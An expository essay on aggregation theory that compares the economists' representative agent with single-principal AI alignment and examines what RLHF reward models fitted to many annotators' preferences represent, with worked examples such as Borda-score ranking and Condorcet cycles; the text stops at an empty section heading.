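# The Representative Agent in Economics as a Precedent for Single-Principal AI Alignment

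## The representative agent and the single principal

In economics, a representative agent is a single imagined optimizer whose choices stand for the combined choices of a whole population. Macroeconomists, who study economy-wide totals such as output, consumption and employment, have relied on the device since the 1970s. Their models use one household to represent millions with different incomes and tastes. Researchers in AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act reliably in accordance with human values, often make what looks like much the same simplification. Single-principal alignment models the humans a system serves as one principal, with one coherent set of preferences for the system to learn and satisfy.

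Critics of the representative agent spent decades working out where it fails. Some of their results are theorems about combining preferences that apply no matter whose preferences they are, so this history could be a precedent for alignment. How good a precedent it is depends partly on what economics uses the representative agent for and what alignment uses the single principal for.

### One household for a whole economy

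The economist's model of a person starts with a utility function, which gives every bundle of goods a number, higher for bundles the person likes better. Demand is what the person buys at given prices and income when they pick the best bundle they can afford. Hoover (2001), in *Does Macroeconomics Need Microfoundations?*, gives the example of a consumer who divides income y between two goods. A unit of the first costs 1, a unit of the second costs p, and utility is log c1 + α log c2, where c1 and c2 are the amounts consumed and α measures how much the consumer cares about the second good. The best affordable bundle has c1 = y/(1 + α), so a consumer with α = 1 spends half their income on the first good and one with α = 3 spends a quarter. The same algebra models saving if the two goods are bread this year and bread next year.

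Suppose many such people meet in a market, each already owning some goods. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want minus the amount they own. An equilibrium is a set of prices at which total excess demand is zero for every good. Economists usually also want the equilibrium to be unique and stable, for reasons Kirman (1992) explains in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* There is little reason to think an economy would ever reach an unstable equilibrium. The standard method of comparing the equilibrium before a policy change with the equilibrium after it also makes little sense if the equilibrium isn't unique, since there may be several possible equilibria after the change.

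The idea of letting one person stand for a class is older than macroeconomics. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth described each of two traders as a "representative particular", an individual with a class of competitors in the background. Kirman remarks that Edgeworth at least had two of them, so they could trade with each other. Around 1890 Alfred Marshall introduced the representative firm for a narrow purpose. According to Hartley (1996), in *Retrospectives*, Marshall needed it to describe the supply curve of an industry whose firms differ. It was a typical firm, rather than the average or median one, at a stage of life where the peculiarities of very young or very old firms did not matter.

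Lionel Robbins attacked the concept in 1928. According to the economics blog Uneasy Money, the developing theory of the profit-maximizing firm soon pushed it out of the textbooks anyway. Hartley argues that critics drove the representative agent out of economics altogether, and that their objections apply just as well to the version that came back.

A crisis over economic policy brought the representative agent back. In the 1960s the Phillips curve, a negative relation between inflation and unemployment, fitted American data well, and the large forecasting models implied that a government could lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Then inflation and unemployment rose together. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) puts US inflation at 12 percent in December 1974 and unemployment at 9 percent the following month.

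Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gave a general reason why such models should fail. Suppose sellers see the price of their own product but cannot tell at once whether a rise reflects demand for that product or inflation everywhere. They respond by producing somewhat more whenever prices rise faster than expected. In simplified form:

output = trend + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

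While average inflation holds steady, expected inflation is constant, and a statistician will find a reliable link between inflation and output. If a government tries to exploit this link by permanently raising inflation, expected inflation will also rise once people understand the new policy. The rise in expected inflation then cancels the effect of higher inflation, and output returns to trend. The statistician's equation therefore can't be used to predict the policy's effect, even though it accurately summarized the earlier data.

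Lucas closes with a more general argument, which became known as the Lucas critique. An economic model is made up of people's decision rules, and those rules change when the things people have to forecast change, so a change of policy changes the model itself. Lucas objected to using existing models to compare untried policies. He mostly did not object to using them for short-term forecasting, which he credited them with doing well.

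Hoover writes that the usual response to Lucas's argument was to build models from "deep parameters", meaning tastes and technology, which should not change when policy does. Economists call this giving macroeconomics microfoundations. But nobody can trace the decision problems of millions of households. Lucas's argument requires a model of people who optimize and form expectations, but it doesn't require that the model have only one household, so the use of a single optimizer needs a separate explanation.

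Kirman offers an explanation for why economists adopted the representative agent. They wanted microfoundations and an equilibrium that was unique and stable. A single textbook individual's excess demand has the properties that guarantee such an equilibrium, but a set of theorems from the early 1970s had shown that the combined excess demand of many such individuals need not have them. Assuming that the whole economy behaves like one individual provides both the microfoundations and the equilibrium, and Kirman thinks macroeconomists who knew the theorems saw no other way to get both.

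Hoover speculates about a second route. In 1928, the year of Robbins's attack, Frank Ramsey treated the question of how much a nation should save as a social planner's problem, without saying how the planner's preferences related to anyone else's. By the early 1950s economists had proved that competitive equilibria are efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody losing, and that markets can reach any efficient outcome after suitable transfers of wealth. So a modeller could solve the planner's problem to find out what the market would do. Modellers tended to overlook the transfers, and they gradually came to treat the planner as a household.

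The modern representative agent had moved far from Marshall's approach, which Hoover compares to describing a typical molecule of a gas. He compares the modern model to treating the whole gas as one enormous molecule, even though no single molecule has pressure or volume.

The takeover was slower than textbook histories suggest. Goutsmedt and colleagues found that the economists Lucas had criticized strongly resisted his critique, and that some official institutions still advised governments using models vulnerable to it four decades later. In academic work, though, the infinitely lived representative household "became a staple of macro models, without raising any eyebrows", according to *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Debortoli and Galí, 2025). The alternatives are heterogeneous-agent models, which track many households differing in income, wealth or preferences. Saïdi, Cherrier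 and Duarte, in *Household heterogeneity in macroeconomic models*, date their rise to between about 1980 and the early 2000s.

### One principal for an AI system

Alignment researchers took the word "principal" from economics. In the principal–agent problem, an employer (the principal) tries to set incentives so that an employee (the agent) will serve the employer's interests. In alignment, the principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI system should act. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that employees have desires of their own, but argue that a robot goes wrong only because it lacks information, since a programmer could install the correct reward function if anyone could write it down.

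"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models the alignment problem as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows the parameter θ, which describes what the human wants, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. Each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot therefore does best by working out what the human wants, and the human does best by helping it do so.

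One of their examples involves paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and can make two items in total. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A human with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them. A robot that began with no view about θ, and that assumes the human simply made what they liked best, will infer that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, and the robot understands this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 in the first round to gain 3.2 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as though the robot were not there is not always the optimal way for the human to play the game.

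All of this concerns one θ. The paper mentions a robot that would serve a group of humans with competing objectives, but only as an interesting extension.

Developers have trained chatbots on the preferences of many people, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Annotators compare pairs of responses to a prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers pool these picks to fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response one score. They then adjust the chatbot to raise its expected score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

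The link between picks and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that an annotator picks A depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50 percent when the scores are equal, about 73 percent when A leads by one point, and about 88 percent when A leads by two. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded picks most probable.

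For two options, this is the same formula that alignment researchers use for a single person who chooses noisily. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call that model Boltzmann rationality. In it, a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, so better options are chosen more often but not always. Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, and 73 choose A. That comparison alone would put A's score about one point above B's. The scores would be the same if 73 annotators firmly preferred A and 27 just as firmly preferred B, or if one wavering annotator judged the pair 100 times and chose A 73 times. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and disagreement as noise around a shared judgment. They also note that it has worked well on tasks where evaluators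 mostly agree, where that assumption does the least harm.

### One user, or everyone as one user

Alignment discussions often conflate two idealizations. One is that an AI system serves a single actual user, whose wants a utility function can describe. The other is that the system serves many people, perhaps all of humanity, who can be treated as one user.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "single-principal" for the case of one human, where the common assumption is that the system should satisfy that person's preferences, and "multi-principal" for the case of several, where it should satisfy their aggregate preferences. They doubt both assumptions, for partly separate reasons. One person's preferences shift over time and conflict between contexts, which is a problem even for an assistant that serves only that person. The economic critique of the representative agent has little bearing on this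 problem, because economists who make it generally grant that each individual is a perfect maximizer and ask what happens when there are many. It bears on the multi-principal assumption, and so applies much more to RLHF with pooled annotators than to a household robot with one owner. But if the "user" is a family or a company, treating it as a single principal already assumes that several people's preferences can be aggregated.

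Representative agents also differ in purpose. A positive representative is one whose choices match the population's total choices, with no claim about anybody's welfare. A normative representative is one whose preferences can also be used to judge whether the population is better or worse off. Economists have wanted the same imaginary household to serve both purposes. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, list uses ranging from explaining business cycles to designing taxes, and designing taxes requires judging welfare as well as predicting choices.

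An AI system also has a target, the objective its designers choose for it to pursue. A target need not represent anyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles and negotiated among the people affected. Such norms could be sensible even if they didn't predict the public's choices or measure its welfare. A proof that some population has no positive representative would therefore not count against a target of that kind, though it would count against a developer who defended a target as simply what people, taken together, want.

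A reward model easily shifts from one of these roles to another. Developers fit it as a positive device, to predict which response an annotator will pick. It becomes a target when they train a chatbot against it. Anyone who then reads a higher score as a better outcome for the people concerned is using it normatively, which the fitting procedure alone does not justify.

### Kirman's four charges

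In an article Hoover calls a brilliant attack, Kirman argued that the representative agent fails even on the questions economists built it to answer, so it cannot be defended by saying it was never meant for studying distribution or coordination. He gave four reasons. First, there is no plausible formal justification for assuming that a collection of maximizers behaves like one maximizer. Second, even if the representative's choices match the population's, it may respond to a change of policy differently from the people it represents. Third, even if the choices still match after the change, the representative may prefer the first of two situations while every individual prefers the second, so its preferences are no guide to which is better. Fourth, when the data reject a representative-agent model, an economist cannot tell whether the theory of behaviour was wrong or only the assumption that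 one person could stand in for everybody.

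## When a population behaves like one person

Kirman's first charge, that nothing justifies treating a collection of maximizers as a single maximizer, rests on theorems about adding up individual choices. Some populations do behave like one person, and economists know several exact conditions for this. It is harder to tell whether a population that nearly meets those conditions will behave nearly like one person.

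### Parallel lines

Suppose food costs 1 per unit, Ann spends half her income on it, and Bob spends a quarter of his. If each has an income of 100, Ann buys 50 units and Bob buys 25, for a total of 75. If 50 of income then moves from Bob to Ann, she buys 75 units and he buys 12.5, for a total of 87.5. The price of food and total income haven't changed, so a single household representing the pair would have to buy both 75 and 87.5 units in the same circumstances.

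An Engel curve shows how much of a good a person buys at each level of income, with prices held fixed. Ann's and Bob's Engel curves are both straight lines, but Ann's is twice as steep. In 1953 William Gorman worked out what it takes to avoid this trouble. He wanted a single demand function D such that, for every way of dividing income among n people,

D(p, y1 + … + yn) = D1(p, y1) + … + Dn(p, yn)

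where p stands for prices and y1 to yn for individual incomes. Such a function exists only if everyone's Engel curves are parallel straight lines. A unit of income taken from one person then reduces demand by exactly as much as it adds when someone else receives it. The lines can start at different heights. If Ann bought 30 units plus a quarter of her income and Bob bought 5 units plus a quarter of his, they would buy 85 units between them whether they split the 200 evenly or three to one.

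This is a strong restriction. Jackson and Yariv summarize Gorman's later work as leaving essentially two possibilities. Either preferences are quasi-linear, so all extra income goes to one particular good, or everyone has the same homothetic preferences, so rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions at given prices. Real households don't fit the homothetic case well, because a poor family usually spends a larger share of its income on food than a rich one.

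Economists have tried loosening the definition. Muellbauer (1976), in *Community Preferences and the Representative Consumer*, let the representative's income depend on the whole income distribution instead of just the total, which allows curved Engel curves and some differences in taste. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, let the representative's preferences also depend on how income is distributed. They think Gorman's representative "almost never exists", but under their looser definition every population with homothetic preferences has a representative, even if tastes differ, as long as incomes don't depend on prices.

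Ann spends 1/2 of her income on food and Bob spends 1/4 of his. If their incomes are equal, together they spend 3/8, the simple average. If Ann has three quarters of the income, they spend 7/16, the average weighted by income. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove a general version. A person's expenditure function gives the cost of reaching a fixed level of utility at each set of prices. Averaging the logarithms of these functions, weighted by income share, gives the logarithm of the expenditure function of a consumer whose demand matches the population's at all prices. An economist can safely use this consumer while the distribution of income stays the same, but needs a different one when it changes.

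According to *Consumer Choice Over Shopping Baskets* (2025), applied researchers who have only market-level data commonly assume that a representative consumer exists and that they can trace its preferences back to those of actual consumers. The paper analyzes linear demand, one of the simplest forms an economist could choose, and finds that usually no such link exists.

### What survives addition

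Ann's and Bob's incomes were fixed sums of money. In a market economy people earn their incomes by selling what they own, so incomes move with prices: a wheat farmer is richer when wheat is dear. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu investigated what economists can infer about total excess demand in such an economy if they know only that each person is a textbook maximizer. Three properties of individual excess demand survive addition:

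- Continuity: a small change in prices changes total excess demand only a little.
- Walras' law: at any prices, the total value of what people want equals the total value of what they own, because everyone spends exactly what their goods are worth.
- Homogeneity of degree zero: doubling every price changes nothing, since only relative prices matter.

In general, no other property of individual demand carries over to the total. Debreu proved that any function with these three properties is the total excess demand of some population of textbook individuals, no more numerous than the goods they trade, at least at prices above a floor that can be as close to zero as one likes. Economists call this the "anything goes" theorem.

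The most important property that a group can lose is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person picks one bundle when they could have afforded another, the axiom forbids them to pick the other bundle later when they could still afford the first. Textbook individuals obey the axiom, but a group of them may violate it. Toda and Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, describe an economy small enough to check by hand, in which two people own equal amounts of two goods and have tastes that mirror each other.

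A tea drinker and a coffee drinker each start with 10 units of tea and 10 of coffee. Drinking x units of either good brings satisfaction of x − x²/30, which peaks at 15 units. The tea drinker weights satisfaction from tea at 0.9 and from coffee at 0.1, and the coffee drinker does the opposite. If both goods cost 1 per unit, the tea drinker ends up with 14 units of tea and 6 of coffee, the coffee drinker has the reverse, and both markets clear.

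If the price of tea rises to 1.25, the tea drinker cuts back slightly, from 14 units of tea to 13.67. But the coffee drinker sells tea, so the higher price makes them richer. They already have nearly all the coffee they can enjoy, so they keep more of their tea, 6.60 units instead of 6. The higher price therefore raises total demand for tea from 20 to 20.27, while demand for coffee falls to 19.67.

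Judged as one person, the pair is now inconsistent. At the old prices, they chose 20 units each of tea and coffee when they could have bought 20.27 of tea and 19.67 of coffee for 39.93, slightly less than their budget of 40. At the new prices, they chose that other bundle when they could have kept the 20 of each they own. No single consumer with ordinary preferences would make both choices, though both members of the pair have ordinary preferences.

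The weak axiom also guarantees a unique equilibrium in almost all cases. If total demand obeyed it, any mixture of two equilibrium price lists would also be an equilibrium, but equilibria are almost always isolated points, so there could be only one. The tea and coffee economy has three, with tea priced at about 0.31, 1 and 3.25. The middle one is unstable. A price slightly above 1 creates a shortage of tea, which pushes the price up until it reaches 3.25. There the coffee drinker has 8.5 units of tea and 14.8 of coffee, while the tea drinker has 11.5 and 5.2. At a price of 0.31 their fortunes are reversed. An economist who knew everything about both people's tastes and possessions still couldn't tell which of them would do well.

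Toda and Walsh call this kind of utility function arguably pathological, and with logarithmic utility the same economy has a single equilibrium. But they also report that economies with more conventional utility functions can have three equilibria. The theorem therefore shows that economies aren't guaranteed to be well behaved, but not how often real economies fail to be.

### People who are almost the same

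*Market Excess Demand in Exchange Economies with Identical Preferences and Collinear Endowments* (Kirman and Koch, 1986) shows that the theorem holds even if everyone has the same preferences and owns goods in the same proportions, so that price changes cannot shift relative incomes. For almost any distribution of relative income chosen in advance, however close to equal, one can still build an economy with any total excess demand function that has the three surviving properties. Perfect equality is the only exception, because everyone would then be identical.

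The shared preferences in such an economy cannot be homothetic, so two people whose incomes differ slightly may divide their budgets quite differently. In general, the population's choices won't match those of one large individual with the preferences everybody shares, who Kirman points out is the obvious candidate for a representative.

Homothetic preferences don't guarantee a representative for nearly identical people either. Gjerstad (1996), in *Multiple Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Homothetic, Nearly Identical Preferences*, studies two people, one of whom owns all of the first good and the other all of the second. If their homothetic preferences were identical, they would have a representative and a single equilibrium. In one example where their preferences differ, the economy has equilibria at relative prices of about 1/4, 1 and 4. Gjerstad proves that such an economy can have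 several equilibria however close the two people's preferences are. In this family of examples, though, closer preferences require the goods to be nearer to perfect complements, like left and right shoes. The result is therefore less worrying for goods in general, but an economist still can't justify using a representative just by observing that people are roughly alike.

### Averaging attitudes to risk

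All these theorems concern people who trade at market prices. Someone comparing two chatbot responses has no budget and faces no prices, so the theorems apply to alignment mainly by analogy. Economists usually give the representative the same type of utility function as the people it represents, with some middling value for a parameter such as risk aversion. Jackson and Yariv ask when this is legitimate, a question that depends less on markets.

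Write V(x; a) for the utility that a person of type a gets from an allocation x. In the case of private allocations, where each person has their own x, Jackson and Yariv look for weights λ1 to λn that sum to 1, and for a representative type ā, such that for every possible set of allocations

λ1V(x1; a1) + … + λnV(xn; an) = V(λ1x1 + … + λnxn; ā)

Except in the trivial case where one person has all the weight, the equation holds if and only if V(x; a) = c·x + h(a) for the types involved, with the same c for everyone and h(ā) equal to the weighted average of the individual h(a) values. Utility has to be linear in the allocation, and a person's type can only add a constant. Because a constant doesn't affect choices over allocations, the theorem permits a representative only where people's differences don't affect what they choose.

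A simple example shows why curved utility fails. Suppose two people with equal weights both have utility √x. If each gets 2 units, average utility is 1.41. If one gets 4 and the other nothing, average utility is 1. The average allocation is 2 in both cases, so the representative's utility is the same in both and cannot match both averages.

The conditions are looser when everyone shares the same x, as with a public park or, arguably, a single chatbot that treats everyone the same. Jackson and Yariv show that a representative whose utility has the same form then exists for every mix of people if and only if V(x; a) = h(a)f(x) + g(x). They assume that the type a varies continuously and that, for at least one x, utility steadily rises or falls with a. That form still excludes most of the utility functions economists use.

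One of those is constant relative risk aversion, where a person's attitude to gambling, say, a tenth of what they have is the same however much they have. The utility function is (x^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a), and a larger a means more caution. Take one person with a = 0.2 and another with a = 0.8, and average their utilities with equal weights. The relative risk aversion of the average is

(0.2x^(−0.2) + 0.8x^(−0.8)) / (x^(−0.2) + x^(−0.8))

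which comes to 0.76 at x = 0.01, 0.50 at x = 1 and 0.24 at x = 100. The average is cautious when there is little to share and bold when there is plenty, although neither person's attitude changes at all. This happens because an extra unit matters far more to the cautious person when x is small (about 40 against 2.5 at x = 0.01) and far less when x is large. An economist who measured both people correctly and gave the representative the average value of 0.5 would be right only at x = 1.

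Jackson and Yariv rule out less than their title, *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, suggests. The averaged utility function above is a valid utility function, and they acknowledge that when outcomes are shared, an average of concave functions is always concave. A group may thus have a representative that belongs to a broader family than its members do, and it is a mistake to assume that the representative belongs to the same narrow family.

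### Averaging patience

The same thing happens with attitudes to time, with odder consequences. A discount factor is the value today of one unit of utility next period. Suppose two people with linear utility and equal weight must choose together between 10 now and 13 next period. One has a discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9. The first values the 13 at 6.5 today and the second at 11.7, so only the second would wait. The average is 9.1, which is less than 10, so the pair takes the 10.

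If both options are moved ten periods later, the choice is between 10 in period ten and 13 in period eleven. Today the first is worth 1.75 on average and the second 2.04, so the pair plans to wait. When period ten arrives and they choose again with equal weights, they take the 10. Neither person alone would ever reverse a choice like this. The pair does because the impatient person places almost no value on anything ten periods away (0.5^10 is about 0.001, against 0.35 for the patient person), so the patient person decides nearly all questions about the distant future.

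*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proves that any weighted average of people who differ only in their discount factors is biased towards the present in this way. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on period t is exactly 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which researchers often use to describe impulsive individuals. An economist who fitted one decision-maker to data from such a population could therefore conclude that its members are impulsive, even though none of them is.

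Giving the group a single compromise discount factor to avoid the reversals can violate the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should too. Jackson and Yariv illustrate this with one person who cares only about the first period and another who cares about all periods equally, represented by a planner with a discount factor of 0.5. Consider a change that adds 1 unit in the first period, takes away 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. Both people gain 1, but the planner values the change at 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and rejects it.

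Jackson and Yariv prove that if people's discount factors all differ, any smooth, time-consistent collective utility function that respects the Pareto principle must be dictatorial, meaning it follows one person's preferences and ignores everyone else's. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because it produces cycles in which one plan beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. They also ran an experiment in which people chose payment streams for others whose discount factors the experimenters had assigned. Three quarters of these planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent.

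Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of "time-consistent" requires more than the term usually means. It usually means that a plan which is best today will still be best tomorrow. Jackson and Yariv's definition also implicitly requires the group to rank future streams in the same way at every date. Without this requirement, the group can keep to its plans without a dictator, provided each person's weight shrinks over time in proportion to their discount factor. In the example of 10 against 13, the impatient person's weight would fall from a half to about 0.3 percent by period ten, and the pair would wait as planned.

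Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally, and ten years later impatient Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha. A planner who starts afresh with equal weights at 70 has a reason to transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada. One who sticks to the original plan leaves the savings alone, which seems more reasonable in this case. I think this example rebuts the claim that groups must be inconsistent, but anyone who re-averages the same people with the same weights at every date will still get reversals.

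### When people share every risk

Macroeconomists can defend the representative agent without assuming that people are alike. Suppose markets are complete, meaning that people can insure themselves against any future event by trading claims on it. Under standard assumptions the resulting equilibrium is efficient, and when utility functions are concave, any efficient allocation maximizes some weighted sum of individual utilities. The modeller can then define the representative's utility from a total X as the largest value of that sum that any division of X could produce. At the prevailing prices, this representative would choose to consume exactly what the economy consumes.

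The representative need not resemble anyone in the population. Suppose the same two people, with risk aversion of 0.2 and 0.8 and equal weights, now divide a total efficiently between them. An extra unit must then be worth the same to each, so the bold person gets the fourth power of the cautious person's share. If the total is 2, each has 1. If it is 0.1, the cautious person has nearly everything, and if it is 1,000, the bold person has about 994. The representative's relative risk aversion is 0.80 at a total of 0.1, 0.32 at 2 and 0.20 at 1,000. The representative is a well-behaved consumer, but its relative risk aversion falls as the total grows, while each person's stays constant.

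The result doesn't contradict Jackson and Yariv's theorem on private allocations. They require the representative to match the group for every possible division of goods, whereas complete markets select one division for each total quantity of goods. Families can do something similar without markets. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev cite work going back to Paul Samuelson in 1956 which found that, under mild conditions, a household behaves like one person if it redistributes income among its members to maximize their joint welfare.

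Kirman regards the complete-markets representative as a "trick". Its choices must match society's only in equilibrium and may differ at other prices. It may therefore respond to a policy change differently from the real economy, partly because the weight it gives each person depends on who owns what. Complete markets are also a demanding assumption, since few people can insure against a disappointing career. The defence does show that a representative can exist for a population with very different tastes, provided some institution keeps allocating resources efficiently and the weights stay fixed.

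### Variety, and better data

Making people more different can sometimes make total demand smoother, even when making them more alike doesn't. Suppose everyone buys one unit of a good whenever its price is below their personal limit. If all the limits are 50, everyone stops buying at once when the price reaches 50. If the limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100, 1 percent of people stop buying with each price rise of 1, so total demand falls smoothly even though each individual's demand drops suddenly.

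Kirman describes two results that develop this idea. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if each higher income class contains a smaller share of people than the one below it, total demand for every good falls as its price rises, even if individual demand does not, and equilibrium is unique and stable. Kirman finds the assumed shape of the income distribution unacceptable, but says Hildenbrand later found an argument that avoids it. Jean-Michel Grandmont gave an example in 1991 in which sufficiently spread-out preferences also make equilibrium unique and stable. People in his example don't have to maximize anything, as long as they stay within their budgets.

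These results seem to clash with Kirman and Koch's finding that even nearly identical people can produce disorderly aggregate behavior. Kirman explains that Hildenbrand assumes an infinitely large population with a finite average income. Extending Kirman and Koch's construction to a population with Hildenbrand's income distribution would make average income infinite.

As Grandmont's spreading of preferences approaches its limit, the whole economy comes to act like one consumer who spends a fixed share of income on each good. Kirman denies that this consumer represents the underlying people in any meaningful way. It is a positive representative at best. It arises because people differ so much, and we can't infer from it what any of them want.

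Another reply is that market data can still count against the theory that individuals maximize, even if total excess demand can look like almost anything. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that this is possible if the economist observes individual endowments or incomes as well as prices and totals.

Suppose Eve spends an income of 30 on fruit in each of two years. In the first year the market has 20 apples at a price of 2 and 5 pears at a price of 1. Since there are only 5 pears, Eve must buy at least 12.5 apples. In the second year there are 5 apples at 1 and 20 pears at 2, so she must buy at least 12.5 pears. Whatever she buys, each year's basket would have cost her at most 22.5 in the other year. In each year she therefore passed over the other year's basket when she could afford it. This violates the weak axiom, so no fixed preferences of the textbook kind can explain her behaviour.

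Without the incomes, the same prices and quantities contradict nothing, because Eve might have had nearly all the money in the first year and other people nearly all of it in the second. Macroeconomists often have only the prices and totals. Developers who pool annotators' choices to fit a reward model are in a similar position when they discard the record of who chose what.

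## What a reward model fitted to many people represents

Once developers discard the record of who chose what, they have only the percentage of annotators who preferred the first response to the second in each pair. Fitting a reward model replaces these percentages with one number per response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Only the differences between these numbers mean anything, because adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted choice the same.

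With two responses, the gap between the reward model's scores can reproduce any percentage of people preferring one to the other, except 0 or 100. Three responses give three pairwise percentages but only two independent gaps, so the scores usually can't reproduce all three.

### Two groups, three responses

Suppose 55 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A. Developers sample every pair equally often and fit Bradley–Terry scores, with A's score fixed at 0. B then gets 0.53 and C gets −0.99.

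| Comparison | Actual share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to both B and C, yet B has the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 63 percent of annotators will choose B over A, but only 45 percent do. Everyone prefers B to C, which favors a wide gap between their scores, while annotators are almost evenly split between A and C, which favors a narrow one. The fit that makes the recorded choices most probable therefore keeps A fairly close to C and puts B above both.

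The predictions are wrong for every pair, but each response's two predicted percentages add up to the same total as its two actual ones. That total is 110 for A, 145 for B (63 + 82 predicted, 45 + 100 actual) and 45 for C. The reward model is thus a positive representative in a limited sense. It reproduces how often annotators choose each response overall, but not how often they choose it over a particular alternative.

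### The Borda theorem

A response's Borda score is its average chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn alternative. If a comparison of a response with itself counts as a tie, worth 0.5, the scores in the example are:

- A: (0.5 + 0.55 + 0.55)/3 = 0.53
- B: (0.45 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.65
- C: (0.45 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 0.32

This is the same order as the fitted scores. Halpern and colleagues set out the general theorem that if developers know the true percentage for every pair and can give each response any score, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses exactly by Borda score.

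The proof is short. Write P(y over z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Fitting means choosing the scores r that minimize

L(r) = −average over pairs (y, z) of P(y over z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))

At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the slope with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z)

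The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is the model's prediction of the same quantity, which is why the sums in the example agreed. Let f(t) be the average over z of σ(t − r(z)). f is the same for every response and always rises with t. Since y's Borda score equals f(r(y)), one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

Ernst Zermelo found the key equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments. He assumed that the results followed what became the Bradley–Terry formula, but the proof uses only the percentages and works whatever produced them. The link with Borda therefore holds even when the formula is wrong, for instance because preferences are intransitive, provided each score can be set independently of the others. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that the link breaks down in such cases, but it is right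 that the result depends on which pairs developers sample. A real reward model doesn't meet the independence condition, because it computes all its scores from shared parameters. Such a model can even rank two responses in the opposite order to every annotator.

B's victory is defensible, since nobody ranks B last, while 45 percent of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority, and they report the classic complaint that it therefore favours bland options over distinctive ones. Choosing A would also be defensible, but a developer who thinks of fitting as measurement may not notice that there is a choice.

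A routine step in preparing the data can reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first replace each pair's percentage with the majority's choice. In the example, the data would then record that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, and A would rank first.

Training then magnifies the differences between scores. In the idealized case, the trained chatbot gives each response in proportion to

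starting probability × exp(β × score)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. If A, B and C start out equally likely and β is 1, the chatbot gives B 1.7 times as often as A. If β is 5, it gives B 14 times as often, or about 93 percent of the time. The Stanford chapter describes the boost as proportional to the Borda score, but B's Borda score is only 1.2 times A's. Only the ordering carries over.

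### When majorities go in circles

In the example so far, majorities rank the responses consistently, with A first, B second and C third. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider a case where majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Two thirds of annotators prefer y1 to y2, two thirds prefer y2 to y3, and two thirds prefer y3 to y1. This can happen even if each annotator's ranking is consistent, as when three equal groups hold the rankings y1 y2 y3, y2 y3 y1 and y3 y1 y2.

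Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores must equal the log-odds of the choice, which for a two-thirds majority is log 2. Going once around the cycle, the three log-odds add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But the three gaps between scores must add up to zero:

(r(y1) − r(y2)) + (r(y2) − r(y3)) + (r(y3) − r(y1)) = 0

No set of scores can satisfy all three comparisons. The best fit gives the responses equal scores and predicts an even split each time, so a reader of the scores would conclude that annotators were indifferent.

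Even if every annotator ranks responses coherently, majority preferences between pairs of responses can form any pattern. For any two responses X and Y, one annotator can rank X first, Y second and the rest in some order, while another ranks the rest in the reverse order, followed by X and then Y. Both prefer X to Y, and they cancel each other out on every other pair. Adding two such annotators for each pair of responses can therefore produce any pattern of majorities. Like the "anything goes" theorem for market demand, this shows only what a population could do.

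However, the majorities in a three-step cycle are limited in size. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200. If the majorities are equal, each can be at most two-thirds, as in the two-thirds cycle.

### Why better representations don't remove disagreement

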